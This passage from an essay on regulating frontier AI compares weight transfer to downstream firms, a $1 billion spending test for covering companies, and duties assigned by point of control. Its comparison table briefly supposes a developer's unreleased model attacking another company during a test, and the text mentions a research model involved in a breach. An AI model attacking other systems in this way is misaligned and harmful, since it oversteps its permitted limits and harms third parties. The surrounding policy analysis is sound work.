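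Transfer also can't help with every product. Engler and Renda describe vendors that sell software with code for training a model but no data. The customer adds its own data, and the software automatically trains the model on it. The vendor understands the code and the customer understands the data, so neither can assess the model properly unless they cooperate.

Developers object that handing over the weights would expose trade secrets and end their control over pricing. Engler replies that high-risk uses matter too much for legislators to defer to those interests. Many recruitment firms would also find the weights hard to use. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a small firm would have to buy or rent specialised chips and hire people who could examine it. One practical benefit for the firm is that its copy would not change whenever the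 developer released an update.

Security is the more serious objection. If a developer gave copies of its model to 300 software companies, a thief could steal it by breaking into the least careful one. Article 55 requires providers to protect models with systemic risk, and wide distribution would make that very difficult. Engler concedes that his proposal would probably make malicious use "mildly worse". He was thinking of fake pornography, harassment and disinformation, but models in 2026 can also find and exploit software flaws.

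Governments may not allow the transfer of weights either. Fast Company Middle East reports that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models for everyone. A government that restricts use through an API is unlikely to let the developer send the weights to a recruitment company abroad.

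A less risky arrangement would leave the weights with the developer but guarantee the downstream firm a fixed version, affordable bulk testing and the results of relevant internal tests. Under the amended Article 25, the help that one provider may owe another already includes access for testing. This arrangement would suit the CV-screening firm better than a copy of the weights it couldn't secure, though the firm would still depend on the developer's honesty about what happened during training.

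### Covering the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose selecting companies first and then regulating their riskiest activities. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

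They prefer this to a compute threshold partly because of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics by reasoning at length before it answered. It had almost certainly used too little training compute to meet the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. They also doubt that legislators can keep defining training compute clearly. They ask whether all the computation used to run a model should count if it keeps learning after release, and whether a small model should be covered if it uses a more efficient design invented by a covered model.

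American law already regulates banks and insurers partly as firms, with duties that vary with their size, but it regulates medicines mainly as products. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how quickly a risk can change. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a pill on the shelf rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does later. They think advanced AI is more like banking.

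The proposal to regulate firms would avoid much of the argument about what counts as a new model. Under a rule about models, a developer that fine-tunes, combines and updates its systems must decide which changes trigger a new report. A company covered by a firm-level rule might instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything it trains, stores or uses. It would also report big decisions in between, whether it called them a release, an update or an experiment. OpenAI's lawyers can argue that the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach was never on the market, but that argument would not help them if the rule applied because of what OpenAI spends.

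The duties could also cover dangers that don't arise from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have one model that can act skilfully but knows little about dangerous biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Someone who tested each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

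Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. The lightest version would require disclosure about training, safety tests and internal use. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspection. Lawfare describes another way to regulate firms, which it reports is under consideration in the US executive branch. A self-regulatory body would set binding rules for all frontier developers, who could appeal against its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body.

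A spending test still has to define which models count. The sample wording counts spending on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", which is close to the AI Act's description of generality. Accountants would have to decide how much of a chip bill went on such models and how much on serving customers or improving a search engine. These definitional problems matter less than they do for a compute threshold, because only a handful of companies spend close to $1 billion and most of those would be well above it.

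### What a spending test misses

A company can build a powerful model for much less than $1 billion. California's threshold for a frontier model is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 56 million chip-hours at the chip speed and utilisation in the EU guidelines' example. If each chip-hour cost $2, the run would cost roughly $110 million. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, but the company could still spend far less than the spending threshold. A company that spent heavily two years ago and then cut back would also fall outside the sample wording, even though it still had its models.

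Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be too narrow if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. They admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing such models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They would still want special rules for the largest companies, whose systems are likely to show new dangers first.

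A developer might also divide its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. American law also has ways to deal with it. Banking regulators apply tests of common control, labour law can treat closely linked companies as one employer, and courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company they have used as a shield. These remedies are less useful against a genuine spin-off, in which a developer's researchers leave, raise their own money and license their old employer's model, because nobody controls both companies.

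Foreign firms are harder to regulate than domestic ones. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks it is broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI within its borders. He is more doubtful about regulating the development of advanced AI worldwide, because governments can't easily verify what developers are doing. An American spending rule would require financial accounts from companies that might have no office, customers or assets in the United States. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, so American software firms could build on it whether or not Moonshot had complied with American rules.

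California's SB 53 already combines the approaches. It identifies frontier developers by training compute and places extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but a revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory that isn't selling anything yet.

### Duties at each point of control

Another approach divides duties according to the decisions each party makes. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, would make model creators responsible for testing their models and deciding whether to release them. Sites that distribute models would be responsible for the files' origin and integrity. Product builders would be responsible for what a system can access and which actions need human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where governments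 set standards for carmakers, require drivers to pass a test, and license the bars that serve drivers.

*Mapping AI Policy* extends the chain back to chip manufacturers and weighs the case for targeting each party. It recommends that policymakers identify the harm first and then the party best placed to prevent it. Laufer thinks the search for one best-placed party is misguided, since a duty on one company changes what the others do. Buytaert's version largely avoids that criticism because it gives several parties duties at once.

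However, attaching duties to control can reward companies for giving up control. A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer has to monitor use, because it no longer can. Buytaert answers that the decision to publish is under the developer's control, and may be the last chance to prevent harm. But he strongly favours open weights and would let a government block a release only on clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition would be hard to meet whenever a similar model was available from another country.

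The table applies the spending test and the control-point approach to five cases. The results are inferences from the proposals, and the wording of an actual law could change them.

| Case | $1 billion spending test | Duties at each point of control |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's unreleased model attacks another company during a test | Covers the developer | Covers the developer if its duties extend to how it runs tests |
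| A small laboratory publishes weights with a dangerous ability | Does not apply | The laboratory must test before it publishes |
| A foreign developer with no local business publishes weights | Very hard to enforce | Local distributors and product builders still have duties |
| The CV tool marks down applicants with career gaps | Reaches the model developer at most | The software firm answers for its scoring instructions, and the employer for how recruiters use the ranking |
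| Components from several firms cause harm only in combination | Covers the combination only if one large company owns the parts | May leave a gap, since each firm controls only its own part |

Legislators could narrow the gap in the last case by requiring whoever assembles a product to test it as a whole. In Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot example, the company that assembled the parts could discover the false alarm without seeing inside any of them. To fix it, the company might still need the classifier's supplier to explain how the score worked or to change it.
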